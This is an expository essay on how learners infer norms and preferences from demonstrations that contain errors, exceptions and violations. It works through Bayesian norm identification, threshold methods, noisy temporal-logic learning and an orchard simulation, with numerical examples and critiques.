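One such assumption is a list of the errors demonstrators make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* models each agent as having beliefs, preferences, a level of random noise and a way of discounting the future, and infers all of these together. In one test, a walker eats at a doughnut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once. If the model leaves out temptation, the inferred preference is for doughnuts. The full model gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, partly because she once took a longer route there that avoided a doughnut shop.

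Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. This result is compatible with an even split, so it supports the model only weakly. The model can make its inference because it allows for giving in to temptation but not for an urge to do the opposite of what one wants, which rules out the mirror-image explanation from the start.

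The same approach could help with the siren. If recklessness is a form of weakness of will, it should be worse when the driver is tired or late, whereas a legal exception applies equally at the start and end of a shift. The learner can compare these predictions with the driver's behaviour. This test would miss a driver who is equally reckless at all hours, so the learner must also assume that such drivers are rare.

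### More drivers and more situations

A personal failing is a less plausible explanation when several drivers behave the same way. If one driver in 20 is reckless with a siren on, the chance that five unrelated drivers all are is about one in 3.2 million. But if the same instructor taught all five that a siren cancels a red light, their agreement shows little more than what that instructor believed. Observing more drivers therefore helps most when they trained in different places.

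Varied circumstances help the learner find out which feature matters. If the driver always switches on her flashing lights and siren together, the learner cannot tell from the record which of them creates the exception, but one approach with only the lights on may be enough to tell. In the single-departure example, the learner could look for approaches at which about half of the remaining candidates hold. Each one roughly halves the list, so six would be enough to find the right candidate among the 40, if one of them is right and the driver makes no slips.

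However, observing the driver in varied situations cannot identify an error of unknown form. Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching an agent in a wide enough range of environments resolves some of the ambiguity about its rewards if the agent acts optimally. If the driver might be irrational in any way, each new situation also allows a new irrationality. For example, the hypothesis that the driver is reckless when the siren is on explains running a red light at an empty junction at night as well as it does at a busy one at noon.

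### Asking the driver

The learner can also ask the driver why she went through the red light. This is the most direct way to find out whether she meant to and would defend it.

The reason she gives can also pick out one exception from the 40. Suppose a driver with a real exception names it 90% of the time and otherwise says nothing, while a driver who slipped admits it 70% of the time and otherwise makes up an excuse, picked at random from the 40 conditions. If she says a police officer waved her on, the probability of that exception rises from 1.7% to about 86%.

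The driver's answer is much weaker evidence if every driver who lies claims that an officer waved her on. Hearing it then raises the probability to only about 13%. The learner should therefore check the answer against other evidence where it can, for example by asking whether an officer was on duty at the junction.

The learner gets less information from a yes-or-no question. If it asks whether going through the light was better than stopping and the driver says yes, she has defended her choice without identifying the condition that justified it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a similar criticism of systems that learn values by asking people which of two options they prefer, because the answers record the conclusions people reach about values but not their reasoning.

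A driver who wrongly believes that a siren cancels red lights will defend running one, and may do so sincerely, so her first answer may not reveal her ignorance. The learner should show her the rule and ask again. If she says she did not know the rule, she made an error. If she points to a clause that exempts ambulances, the learner has found the exception and can read its limits, such as whether she must slow down first.

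Asking the driver for her reasons does not avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because her answer is also behaviour. The learner must assume that she is usually honest and knows her own reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's assessments of their own values and rationality can change with details as minor as question order. This is a bigger problem when the learner asks about her general preferences than when it asks why she drove through a particular red light, since she may answer the second question with something it can check.

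## Travellers and a cleaning robot: norms learned with a tolerance for violations

A learner that can only watch must decide how many departures from a rule to accept before giving the rule up. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, start with a learner that accepts none, a design they first presented in 2013. This learner knows every route travellers can take to their destinations. When it sees a journey, it works out where the traveller was going and which other routes would have taken her there.

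The learner begins with a list of every possible obligation and removes one as soon as a traveller fails to meet it. It infers possible prohibitions from the routes travellers don't take. If a traveller goes from Aberdeen to Paris and avoids London, where she could have changed planes, the learner lists "do not pass through London" as a possible prohibition. Once anybody passes through London, it deletes that prohibition permanently, even if a thousand travellers have gone out of their way to avoid the city. Like Scheutz and Little's learner in the supermarket, it treats a single error as permission and ends up with a rule that is too loose.

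Oren and Meneguzzi repair this by counting. For the London ban, the learner counts the journeys that avoided London when a route through it was available, and the journeys that went through it. It keeps the ban if the first number divided by the second exceeds a threshold. With 97 journeys one way and 3 the other, the ratio is about 32, so a threshold of 20 keeps the ban and a threshold of 50 drops it. Nothing in the method tells the learner which threshold to use. (For obligations, the published pseudocode never raises the count against the norm, which looks like an oversight.)

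There is little evidence that the method works. Oren and Meneguzzi mention an unpublished trial of an earlier version on a simulated road network. It found the norms when every driver complied, but it also inferred many false obligations when it had seen only a few journeys. They do not report testing the threshold. They also acknowledge that their norms cannot express contrary-to-duty obligations, so the method cannot distinguish a traveller who makes amends for a violation from any other traveller.

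### Weighing each journey

Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, replace the threshold with Bayes' rule in odds form. They represent the world as a graph, a set of places joined by one-way links, and write norms about movement through it in a small part of linear temporal logic. A norm takes one of six forms:

| When it applies | Obligation | Prohibition |
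|---|---|---|
| At any point in the journey | Pass through *n* | Never enter *n* |
| Immediately after *m* | Go to *n* next | Do not go to *n* next |
| At any later point after *m* | Pass through *n* | Never enter *n* |

For each candidate norm, the learner keeps the odds that this norm exists against the possibility that there are no norms at all. To update them, it needs to know how probable a journey is in each case, so Cranefield and colleagues assume that travellers choose routes in three steps:

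1. The traveller lists every route to her destination.
2. She decides whether to comply with the norm. The probability that she does is the compliance rate, which the learner has to assume.
3. If she complies, she picks at random from the routes that do not violate the norm. Otherwise she picks at random from all the routes, and may comply by chance.

In one of their graphs, a traveller goes from *a* to *d* through either *b* or *c*. Suppose the candidate norm is "never *b*" and the compliance rate is 99%. If the norm exists, the probability that she goes through *c* is 0.99 + 0.01 × ½ = 0.995. If there are no norms, it is 0.5. A trip through *c* therefore multiplies the odds on the norm by 0.995 / 0.5 = 1.99. The probability that she goes through *b* is 0.01 × ½ = 0.005 if the norm exists and 0.5 if it does not, so a trip through *b* multiplies the odds by 0.01, which cancels the effect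 of about seven trips through *c*.

At a compliance rate of 70%, the two factors are 1.7 and 0.3, so one violation cancels the evidence from only about two compliant trips. The table starts from odds of 1 to 2, the figure Cranefield and colleagues use in their experiments.

| | 99% compliance assumed | 70% compliance assumed |
|---|---|---|
| After ten trips through *c* | 487 to 1 | 101 to 1 |
| After one further trip through *b* | 4.9 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
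| After a second trip through *b* | 1 to 21 | 9 to 1 |

As with the threshold, only the two counts matter, not the order of the trips. The assumed compliance rate replaces the threshold in determining how many violations the learner tolerates. If the learner assumes 99% compliance, the odds on "never *b*" rise in the long run as long as fewer than about 13% of trips go through *b*. If it assumes 70%, the limit is about 31%.

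The Bayesian method still improves on counting, because it accounts for what else the traveller could have done. Suppose ten routes led from *a* to *d* and only one went through *b*. A traveller with no norm would usually avoid *b* anyway, so at 99% compliance each trip that avoids it multiplies the odds by 1.11, and the learner needs about 44 such trips to offset one violation. A simple count gives each of these trips the same weight whether the traveller had one alternative or nine.

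Cranefield and colleagues use the four-place graph to show that two norms can be impossible to tell apart. A ban on going to *b* after *a* has the same effect as an obligation to go to *c* after *a*, so the two always have the same odds. If somebody built a third road, the ban would allow travellers to use it but the obligation would not, so a learner that had settled on the obligation would have a rule that is too strict.

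### What a sanction adds

The learner also watches for sanctions, such as an angry gesture at a traveller. It can recognise disapproval without knowing which norm is behind it. Cranefield and colleagues allow for violations that nobody notices, violations that somebody notices but lets pass, and punishments that have nothing to do with any norm. In their experiments, an onlooker notices a violation with probability 0.99 and sanctions it with probability 0.99, and an unrelated punishment follows any step with probability 0.01. The probability of seeing a sanction after a step is then:

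| | Sanction | No sanction |
|---|---|---|
| The step violates the candidate norm | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.980 | 0.020 |
| The step does not violate it | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If there are no norms, no step can violate one and the bottom row always applies. A sanction on entering *b* therefore multiplies the odds on "never *b*" by 0.980 / 0.01, or about 98. The absence of a sanction there divides them by about 50. The learner then multiplies this factor by the one for the choice of route:

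| Trip through *b* | 99% compliance assumed | 70% compliance assumed |
|---|---|---|
| With a sanction | Odds almost unchanged (× 0.98) | Odds × 29 |
| Without a sanction | Odds ÷ 5,000 | Odds ÷ 170 |

When violations are common, a punished violation is good evidence for the norm. This improves on the threshold, which can only count a violation as evidence against the norm.

However, this learner handles lawful exceptions badly. Suppose doctors on call may go through *b*, so nobody sanctions them when they do. The missing sanction could distinguish an exception from a violation, as the missing fine did for the seaside fence. But this learner's candidate norms include no exception for doctors, so it counts the missing sanction as evidence against the whole ban. At 99% compliance, three trips by doctors divide the odds on "never *b*" by about 127 billion, while three trips by punished offenders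 barely change them.

### The method against its rivals

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a random graph of 35 places. They compared it with two earlier methods, Oren and Meneguzzi's threshold learner and a data-mining method by Savarimuthu and colleagues that looks for events that lead to sanctions. Each method learned from 20 journeys, with sanctions, and each test was repeated 50 times. The violation rate, the share of journeys on which the traveller ignored the norms, ranged from 1% to 100%. At 100%, the choice of route contains no information about the norms, so a method can learn only from the sanctions.

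The measures concern behaviour, not the wording of the norms. Precision here is the share of the learner's own journeys that comply with the true norms (looseness lowers it), and recall is the share of permitted journeys that it is willing to make (strictness lowers it). After 20 journeys, the averages were:

| Violation rate | Bayesian: precision / recall | Data mining: precision / recall | Threshold: precision / recall |
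|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Cranefield and colleagues say the rival methods inferred too many norms and so rejected journeys that the true norms allowed. This explanation fits the threshold learner, which ended with 25 to 27 norms on average, compared with about 18 for the Bayesian learner. It does not fit the data-mining method, which ended with only 8 to 17, so that method's errors must have come from choosing the wrong norms rather than too many.

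The threshold learner has two features that would make it strict. First, it needs no positive evidence for a ban, so after 20 journeys it may treat any place that nobody has visited as forbidden. Second, the experimenters set its threshold at 0.5. If they applied this to the ratio in the published algorithm, a ban would survive until twice as many journeys had broken it as had respected it. A higher threshold might have done better, although it would not have helped with the unvisited places.

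The comparison also favours the Bayesian method, as its designers acknowledge. The three methods can express different kinds of norm, and the designers wrote the true norms in the language of their own method. They reply that they scored behaviour, not the norms themselves. This only partly answers the objection, since a learner that cannot express a norm will often fail to follow it.

At a violation rate of 1%, the best-performing method's recall rose from 43% after one journey to 96% after twenty, but its precision rose only from 63% to 65%. Watching more journeys taught it what it could safely do, but it still broke a true norm on about one journey in three. This happened even though it was designed to be cautious and always adopted its 18 highest-ranked norms, including any that were less probable than there being no norm. The scenario had seven norms, so at least eleven of those 18 were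 wrong or restated others.

In a longer run at a violation rate of 30%, sanctions raised precision but lowered recall. Cranefield and colleagues suggest that unrelated punishments put the learner off harmless routes, which is how somebody else's bad temper can make a learned rule too strict. (Their conclusion, oddly, credits sanctions with improving recall.)

### How far a robot falls short

The travel methods check whether each journey broke a norm, while Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure how badly a norm was broken. Their violation cost is the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete from a trace for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less.

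With the formula "always *clean*" and a discount of 0.9 per step (chosen here for illustration), a room that is dirty only at the first and fourth steps incurs a penalty of 1 + 0.9³ = 1.73, because deleting those two steps satisfies the formula. A room that is dirty for ever incurs a penalty of 10. Checking only whether the formula is true would not distinguish the two rooms.

The formula "always true" has zero cost whatever the robot does, so a low cost alone does not make a formula a good norm. The learner therefore subtracts the cost expected from an agent acting at random. "Always true" then scores zero, and the best formulas are those that the demonstrator mostly satisfies and a random agent mostly breaks. The learner also minimises the number of symbols in a formula. It searches by genetic programming, which alters and recombines a population of formulas over many generations, and reports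 those that no other formula beats on both fit and length.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tried this in two small worlds. The first has a good state, a bad state and an agent that wants always to be in the good one. Each attempt to get there succeeds only 1% of the time. In three demonstrations of ten steps each, the agent tried every time and got there once. When the learner scored only the states that occurred, the correct formula, "always *good*", was among the best in two of 20 runs. In the other 18, the learner chose "always false", a norm that no agent could obey.

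The learner did much better when it scored the agent's actions by their expected outcomes. "Always *good*" was then among the best formulas in all 20 runs. The change makes it possible to identify one kind of demonstrator error, inability to comply. The learner can distinguish an agent who keeps trying and failing from one who doesn't care only if it accounts for how likely each action was to succeed.

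The second world contains a vacuum-cleaning robot whose norm is to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. The room starts with five units of dirt, and the robot with three units of battery. The robot vacuums twice, returns to its dock to recharge, vacuums twice more and returns again. After ten steps, one unit of dirt remains. The learner received this demonstration three times, and in all 20 runs it found "the room is always clean" and "the room will always eventually be clean". It never reported the true norm, which was longer than the second formula and fitted the demonstration less well.

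The room was dirty at every step of the demonstration, so the robot never satisfied "the room is always clean". The formula scored well because a robot acting at random would do even worse. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the formulas their learner found describe the behaviour better than the true norm, since they are simpler and produce the same behaviour. Their argument is fair for this room, but a robot that also had a mop could satisfy "eventually clean" without vacuuming, which the true norm does not allow.

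The robot departs from the norm of vacuuming to go to its dock whenever it has one unit of battery left. A person watching would probably conclude that it vacuums unless its battery is low. The learner could not express this rule, because its vocabulary had a term for a dead battery but none for a low one. It could only count the steps the robot spent not vacuuming, just as it would have if the robot had stopped at random.

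A learner with a poor description of the situation can also mistake obedience for error. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, imagine a robot that should care for a patient if and only if the patient's last signal gave consent. Most of the time the patient gives no signal, so the right action depends on an earlier one. A learner that sees only the present sees the robot sometimes give care and sometimes withhold it in circumstances that look identical. Kasenberg and colleagues ran a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning on such behaviour 500 times, and in every run the resulting robot did the wrong thing at between 30% and 70% of steps. A temporal formula can state the norm exactly, although they note that their own search would take a long time to find it.

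They also gave the norm learner a demonstrator that had no norms and moved around a grid of 16 squares in pursuit of randomly assigned rewards. The learner produced norms anyway, and by following them it often earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. Such norms are useful for imitation, but their good fit is no evidence that a norm exists. Cranefield and colleagues at least compare each norm with the possibility that there are no norms.

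Another weakness of violation cost as a measure of wrongdoing is that it depends on how long a violation lasts rather than how serious it is. A one-second collision has a lower violation cost than a minute parked on a yellow line. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) concede that duration is probably the wrong measure for real moral norms. They also learn how much weight a demonstrator gives to each of several conflicting norms, which offers another explanation for some departures. Oddly, the discount also makes the timing of a violation matter. At 0.9 per step, a violation at the twentieth step counts about an eighth as much as the same violation at the start.

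### Short formulas from noisy traces

Engineers face a related problem when they want to recover a system's specification from records of its behaviour. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021) start with traces labelled acceptable or unacceptable and look for a formula that is true of the first group and false of the second. A long enough formula can always do this by describing every trace individually, but it would be useless as a rule and would include any labelling mistakes.

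They therefore set a tolerance, written κ, and look for the smallest formula that misclassifies at most that share of the traces. The size of a formula is the number of distinct parts it contains, so "always not *b*" has size 3: *b*, "not *b*" and the whole. The search works as follows:

1. Start with formulas of size 1.
2. Translate the problem into a set of constraints. Those that make the formula grammatical and give it its correct meaning are compulsory. Those that require it to classify each trace correctly are optional, and each is worth an equal share of the total.
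3. Use a standard solver to find the formula of this size that satisfies the most optional constraints.
4. If it misclassifies a share of traces no greater than κ, stop. Otherwise, increase the size by one and repeat.

The tolerance made the search quicker and the formulas shorter. On 148 test problems with 5% noise, an earlier method that requires a perfect fit ran out of time on 124, and its formulas had an average size of 5.96. With κ at 5%, the new method ran out of time on 87, and its formulas had an average size of 2.95. Noise barely increased the average size of the new method's formulas, which was 2.86 on the same problems without noise.

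If the tolerance is too generous, the learner can settle on a rule that treats every trace alike. Gaglione and colleagues give the example of a sample with one acceptable trace and 99 unacceptable ones. If the learner may misclassify a tenth of them, the smallest formula that passes is "false", which forbids everything. With the proportions reversed, it would be "true", which allows everything. Their second algorithm, which builds a decision tree from several small formulas, avoids this by giving the acceptable traces half of the total weight and the unacceptable traces the other half, however many there are of each.

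A norm learner has a more basic difficulty, because nobody labels the behaviour it sees. If it treats everything people do as acceptable, the rule "true", which permits everything, fits perfectly at any tolerance. The learner also needs examples of unacceptable traces. Sanctions are the obvious source, though they are incomplete and sometimes wrong.

The 2025 survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* suggests that almost all methods that learn formulas by solving constraints could adopt a tolerance in the same way. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) distinguish two kinds of noise, wrong labels on correct traces and traces that the sensors recorded wrongly. To handle the second kind, their learner considers every trace that differs from the record in at most a given number of details, and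 accepts a formula if it fits at least one of them. In such cases the demonstrator may have done nothing unusual, like the nurse who washed her hands out of sight. The learner also has a tolerance κ for records that no correction within that limit would make fit the formula.

They tested it on an air-conditioning system with the rule "whenever the room is hot and occupied, the cooling is on at the next step". They corrupted the traces slightly and set κ to 25%. Gaglione and colleagues' method returned short formulas that missed the rule, such as "the room is hot at the next step". In three of four tests, the new method returned "whenever the cooling is on, the room is occupied".

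Fahim and colleagues count this as a partial success, and it does connect the right things. But it forbids cooling an empty room, which the true rule allows, and fails to require cooling a hot, occupied one. They describe their results as preliminary, and they judged how close each formula came to the truth by inspection, without a numerical measure.

A learner can avoid noise if it has a reliable teacher. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the learner chooses traces and asks a teacher whether each one satisfies the hidden formula. The learned formula must agree with all the teacher's answers, so there is no tolerance to set. The learner may stop with an approximately correct formula, but this allows for errors on traces it has not asked about, not for mistakes by the teacher. If a human teacher mislabelled one trace, the learner would have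 to find a formula that fits the wrong label.

### One allowance for every departure

Suppose the learner has watched 100 trips along the road from *a* to *d*, of which 20 went through *b*. In one town, those 20 travellers were doctors on call, who are allowed through. In another, they were ordinary travellers who forgot the ban. If we ignore sanctions, the learner multiplies the odds by one factor 80 times and by the other 20 times in both towns, so it reaches the same answer.

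| Compliance assumed | Odds on "never *b*" | If the 20 were doctors | If the 20 forgot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | About 1 to 25 million billion | Drops the ban for everyone: too loose | Drops a ban that exists: too loose |
| 70% | About 48 million to 1 | Applies the ban to doctors: too strict | Correct |

In the first town, the right rule is "never *b* unless you are a doctor on call", and no compliance rate leads the learner to it. With a low tolerance for departures the learner gives up the ban, and with a high one it enforces the ban against people who are exempt. The odds are enormous in either case, so the learner would be very sure of a wrong rule. The threshold learner must also either keep the ban or drop it. Its ratio is 80 to 20, or 4, so it keeps the ban at a threshold of 3 and drops it at a threshold of 5.

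Formula learners may also miss the exception, even though temporal logic can express it if the traces record who is a doctor. Suppose an inspector labels 200 trips by fining 100 ordinary travellers who went through *b*, but not the 90 who went through *c* or the ten doctors who went through *b*. The formula "eventually *c*", which on this graph amounts to "never *b*", has size 2 and misclassifies only the ten doctors' trips, or 5% of the total. The correct formula, "always (*b* → *doctor*)", misclassifies none but has size 4.

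With κ at 5%, the search stops at size 2, before reaching the correct formula, because the tolerance meant for mistakes also covers the exception. With κ at 4%, the search continues and finds the exemption for doctors.

Suppose instead that the ten were ordinary offenders whom the inspector missed. The learner gets the rule right with κ at 5%, but with κ at 4% it has to excuse at least two of them. If the traces also record the weather, and it happened to be raining on a few of those ten trips but on none of the 100 that ended in a fine, the learner may adopt an overly loose rule that lets travellers use *b* in the rain.

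So the right tolerance depends on how many of the departures are mistakes, which is what the learner was trying to find out. An engineer may know how often a sensor fails and can set κ accordingly. A newcomer to a town doesn't know how often its people forget or how often its inspectors look away. To tell the doctors from people who forgot, the learner would have to look for a pattern among the departures before counting any of them towards the tolerance.

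## Agents in an orchard: learning too many norms and missing a hard one

Avoiding London is stronger evidence of a ban if the quickest route went through London. Cranefield and colleagues' learner doesn't account for this, because it assumes a fixed compliance rate and treats all routes as equally attractive. Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan's learner does, in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. It computes what self-interested agents would do under each candidate norm, and looks for behaviour that self-interest alone would not explain.

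### The orchard and its norms

The agents live in a simulated orchard. An agent gains 1 point for eating an apple and loses 0.01 for every action. Apples grow back faster when there are more apples around them, and more slowly as the nearby river gets dirtier. The river gets dirtier unless an agent cleans it. Coloured ground marks each agent's territory, but other agents can enter it. An agent's appearance shows whether it is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

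The experienced agents follow five norms:

- Do not pick an apple that has too few others around it.
- Do not take apples from another agent's territory.
- If you are a farmer, pay your cleaner in apples.
- If you are a cleaner, clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty.
- If you are an egalitarian, clean the river too.

The first two are prohibitions. Each combines a type of action with the outcome that makes it a violation, so moving to a square breaks the second norm only if the square holds apples and lies in foreign territory. The other three are obligations, which have a trigger, a goal and a deadline. Once the dirt passes 30%, a cleaner has 20 steps to clean the river. A cleaner that misses this deadline violates the norm, even if it spent all 20 steps trying to reach the river.

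### From plans to probabilities

The learner assumes that all the other agents follow the same norms and know them with certainty, so it can pool evidence from everyone it watches without guessing what each agent believes. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that this assumption may be false, since the others may still be learning. The learner also can't attribute a violation to ignorance, so if an agent breaks a norm it has never heard of, the learner counts this as evidence that the norm does not exist.

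For each candidate norm, the learner then does the following:

1. It plans as the other agent would if the norm were in force, and estimates the value of each available action. Breaking a prohibition costs 1 point, and fulfilling an obligation earns 1.
2. It converts these values into probabilities. The probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value, so agents usually choose well but sometimes choose badly.
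3. It becomes more confident in the norm if the agent's action was more probable with the norm than without it.

Suppose an agent stands beside a neighbour's apple and can take it or leave it. This example ignores the cost of acting and anything that happens later. Without a norm, taking the apple is worth 1 and leaving it is worth 0, so the agent leaves it 27% of the time. With a ban on taking it, both actions are worth 0, so the agent leaves it 50% of the time. Each apple left alone therefore multiplies the odds on the ban by 1.86. The learner starts by giving each norm a probability of 5% and adopts it at 95%, so it would adopt the ban after ten such apples.

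Now suppose the neighbour's square is empty and the candidate norm is a ban on entering it. Under the model, an agent with no reason to go there would enter half the time without the ban and 27% of the time with it. Seeing the agent stay out therefore multiplies the odds of the ban by 1.46. The learner becomes more confident in the ban even though the agent gave up nothing by complying.

### What 300 steps taught the learner

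In the main experiment, a learner with the egalitarian role watched three experienced agents, one in each role, for 300 steps. It considered 68 candidate norms and had no sanctions to learn from. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan varied how many of the five norms the experienced agents followed, and ran each condition 13 times.

Precision here is the share of the learner's adopted norms that were real, and recall is the share of real norms that it adopted. The table shows the results with all five norms active. The last two columns are rough estimates derived from the published averages.

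| Steps watched | Precision | Recall | True norms adopted | Surplus norms adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 47% | 25% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 43% | 57% | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 225 | 34% | 79% | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 300 | 32% | 83% | 4.2 | 8.8 |

The learner needed only 300 steps, which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compare with the millions that an earlier method needed to learn norms as habits, without representing them as rules. But in the second half of the experiment it adopted about five surplus norms and only one or two true ones. When just one norm was active, it still ended up with about nine surplus norms, and precision fell to 6%. The number of surplus norms seems to depend more on how long the learner watches than on how many norms are active.

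### The payment that farmers struggled to make

The learner did badly on the farmers' duty to pay, with an average confidence in this norm of only 0.4 after 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that it often concluded that the norm did not exist, so the average may combine those runs with others in which it was fairly sure of the norm.

They think the learner probably missed the norm because it was hard to satisfy. A farmer had to run after its cleaner to hand over the apples. The learner saw few payments and mistook inability for the absence of a norm, an error that makes its rules too loose. This did not affect the learner's own conduct, since it was not a farmer, but it would have if the learner had later taken over a farmer's role.

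This explanation is plausible but untested, because no experiment made payment easier and then checked whether the learner found the norm. Rarity alone does not seem to explain why the learner missed the payment norm, since the cleaner also did its duty only occasionally and the learner picked up that norm.

The learner missed the norm even though it could see farmers chasing their cleaners, and the published settings suggest why the chases counted for so little. Future points lose 10% of their value with each step, so a payment ten steps away is worth 0.35 now, and one twelve steps away is worth 0.28. A farmer who intends to pay is therefore only about 7% more likely to step towards a cleaner ten steps away than to step in the opposite direction, which makes a chase hard for the learner to distinguish from wandering.

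### Norms that nobody was following

Some surplus norms concerned situations that never arose. The learner concluded, for example, that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The experienced agents had no such norm, but they cleaned the river regularly, so it never got that dirty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

The planning step may explain how the learner could gain confidence in a ban that nobody had a chance to break. An agent who would have to stand still in a filthy orchard has a reason to keep the river clean. Cleaning therefore fits the imaginary ban as well as the real duty. A learner that adopted the ban would be too strict, and if the river ever did pass 55%, it would stand still just when somebody needed to walk over and clean it. Sanctions would not correct the mistake, since nobody enters the situation in which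 a sanction could be given or withheld. (Language models can also turn a coincidence into a rule: in *NormGym* (2026), one interpreted other agents' habitual pauses as queueing.)

Other surplus norms came from the way the learner updates its beliefs. The 68 candidate norms can form nearly 300 billion billion sets, too many to compare, so the learner considers each norm separately, as if it were the only one in force. If two norms predict the same behaviour, both get full credit for it.

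Suppose a cleaner has two candidate duties, one to clean when the river is more than 30% dirty and the other when it is more than 40% dirty. Each time the cleaner cleans, that action is three times as likely if one or both duties apply as if neither does. The learner sees six cleanings with the dirt above 40%, then three with it between 30% and 40%. These numbers are invented, except for the 5% starting probability.

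| | Each norm alone | Both norms together |
|---|---|---|
| After six cleanings above 40%: "clean above 30%" | 97.5% | 51% |
| After six cleanings above 40%: "clean above 40%" | 97.5% | 51% |
| After three more at 30–40%: "clean above 30%" | 99.9% | 97% |
| After three more at 30–40%: "clean above 40%" | 97.5% | 8% |

A learner that considers the norms together can't tell which duty applies after six cleanings, because either would explain them. The next three cleanings fit only the 30% duty. Once that duty is well established, it also accounts for the first six, leaving little reason to believe in the other. Statisticians call this explaining away. The orchard learner can't do it, so it adopts both norms.

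In this case the extra norm is harmless, because anyone who cleans at 30% also satisfies a duty to clean at 40%. The low precision therefore exaggerates how badly the learner would behave. But overlap can also make a learner too strict. If agents leave an apple alone when fewer than three others are nearby, that behaviour also fits a ban on picking with fewer than eight nearby. The learner gives up the stricter ban only if it sees enough agents picking apples with between three and seven others nearby. Scoring the learner's behaviour, as Cranefield and colleagues did, would have separated the harmless extra norms from the harmful ones.

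### Passing norms on

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether norms would persist as agents died and newcomers replaced them. They used six agents, two in each role, and three of the six knew the norms at the start. Each newcomer inherited its predecessor's role but gave every norm a probability of only 5%. The ban on picking apples with too few other apples around them persisted easily, even when agents lived for just 50 steps.

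The group eventually forgot all three obligations, even when its agents lived for 600 steps, twice as long as the single learner had needed. This loss mattered because, in a separate comparison, groups with the five norms earned more and kept their fields alive. The cleaning duties seemed to contribute more than the limits on picking.

One reason is that newcomers had fewer agents to learn obligations from. Everyone obeyed the prohibitions, so a newcomer could learn them by watching five others. Each obligation applied to only one role, so a new cleaner, for example, had only one other cleaner to learn from.

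Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that the way the agents handled uncertainty also contributed. Every ten steps, each agent drew a fresh set of norms to follow, choosing each norm with a probability equal to its confidence in it. An agent that was 80% sure of a duty, and needed 30 steps to fulfil it, would have to draw that duty three times in a row. This would happen about half the time, and otherwise the agent would stop partway and return to collecting apples.

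Observers assumed that everyone knew the norms for certain, so they could not recognise an abandoned attempt as hesitation. Seeing one made them less confident in the duty, and they then abandoned it more often themselves. The experiment does not show how much this mattered compared with the shortage of examples, because both factors had changed since the first experiment.

Errors can create norms as well as destroy them. In another experiment, three learners started with no established norms and tried out ones they thought possible. When one learner happened to comply with a norm, the others became more confident in it and began to follow it too. They settled on a useful duty for egalitarians to clean the river in eight of 13 runs, and on a useless ban on moving while facing east in six. (The published table gives these frequencies as 0.61% and 0.46%, but with 13 runs they must be proportions.)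 Once the learners had settled on a norm, it existed, so their belief in it was no longer mistaken.

People can also lose parts of a norm, although talking helps. In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (Yu and Thompson, 2026), 674 pairs of people chose spaces in a virtual car park. Partners paid less if they chose different spaces of the same colour, and much more if they chose the same space. Each person had first learned one of three procedures from an earlier participant's description. The table shows how many pairs were still using an inherited procedure at the end.

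| | Could chat halfway through | Could not chat |
|---|---|---|
| Partners learned the same procedure | 59% | 24% |
| Partners learned different procedures | 52% | 11% |

Some pairs who could not chat kept a simplified version of their procedure. One procedure had the partners take turns at the cheapest space, and the simplified version dropped the turns, so the same person always got the better deal. These people learned from explicit descriptions and had to pass a test, so the experiment does not show how well they would have inferred the procedures by watching. But it suggests that a short conversation can preserve a norm that behaviour alone would not, and the orchard agents could not ask each other questions.

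### Adding ability and opportunity

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan conclude that better learners should distinguish agents that fail to comply with a norm from agents that have no norm, and recognise when agents comply by accident. To make the first distinction, a learner must model ability, meaning how likely an agent is to succeed if it tries. Suppose a farmer pays on three of ten occasions, and a farmer with no duty would pay 5% of the time. If the learner expects a farmer with a duty to manage to pay 90% of the time, this record counts against the norm by about 1,200 to 1. If it knows that a farmer with a duty would manage to pay only 30% of the time, the same record favours the norm by about 25 to 1.

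By assuming a low enough success rate, the learner could explain away almost any failure, as it could with a generous noise tolerance, so it needs separate evidence, such as how far away the cleaner was. If farmers pay when the cleaner is close and fail when it is far away, distance probably explains the failures, but farmers could also have an exception for distant cleaners. The farmer's behaviour before the deadline can distinguish these explanations, since an exempt farmer would have no reason to run after the cleaner. The learner should therefore give attempts to pay much more weight than the orchard learner does.

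To tell obedience from accidental compliance, the learner needs a model of opportunity. Before counting an action as obedience to a ban, it should check whether the agent could have broken the ban and would have gained by doing so. Leaving a ripe apple alone would then count as obedience, but staying off an empty square would not. The ban on moving above 55% dirt would get no support until the river became that dirty. However, the learner would be slow to discover real bans on things that people seldom want to do.

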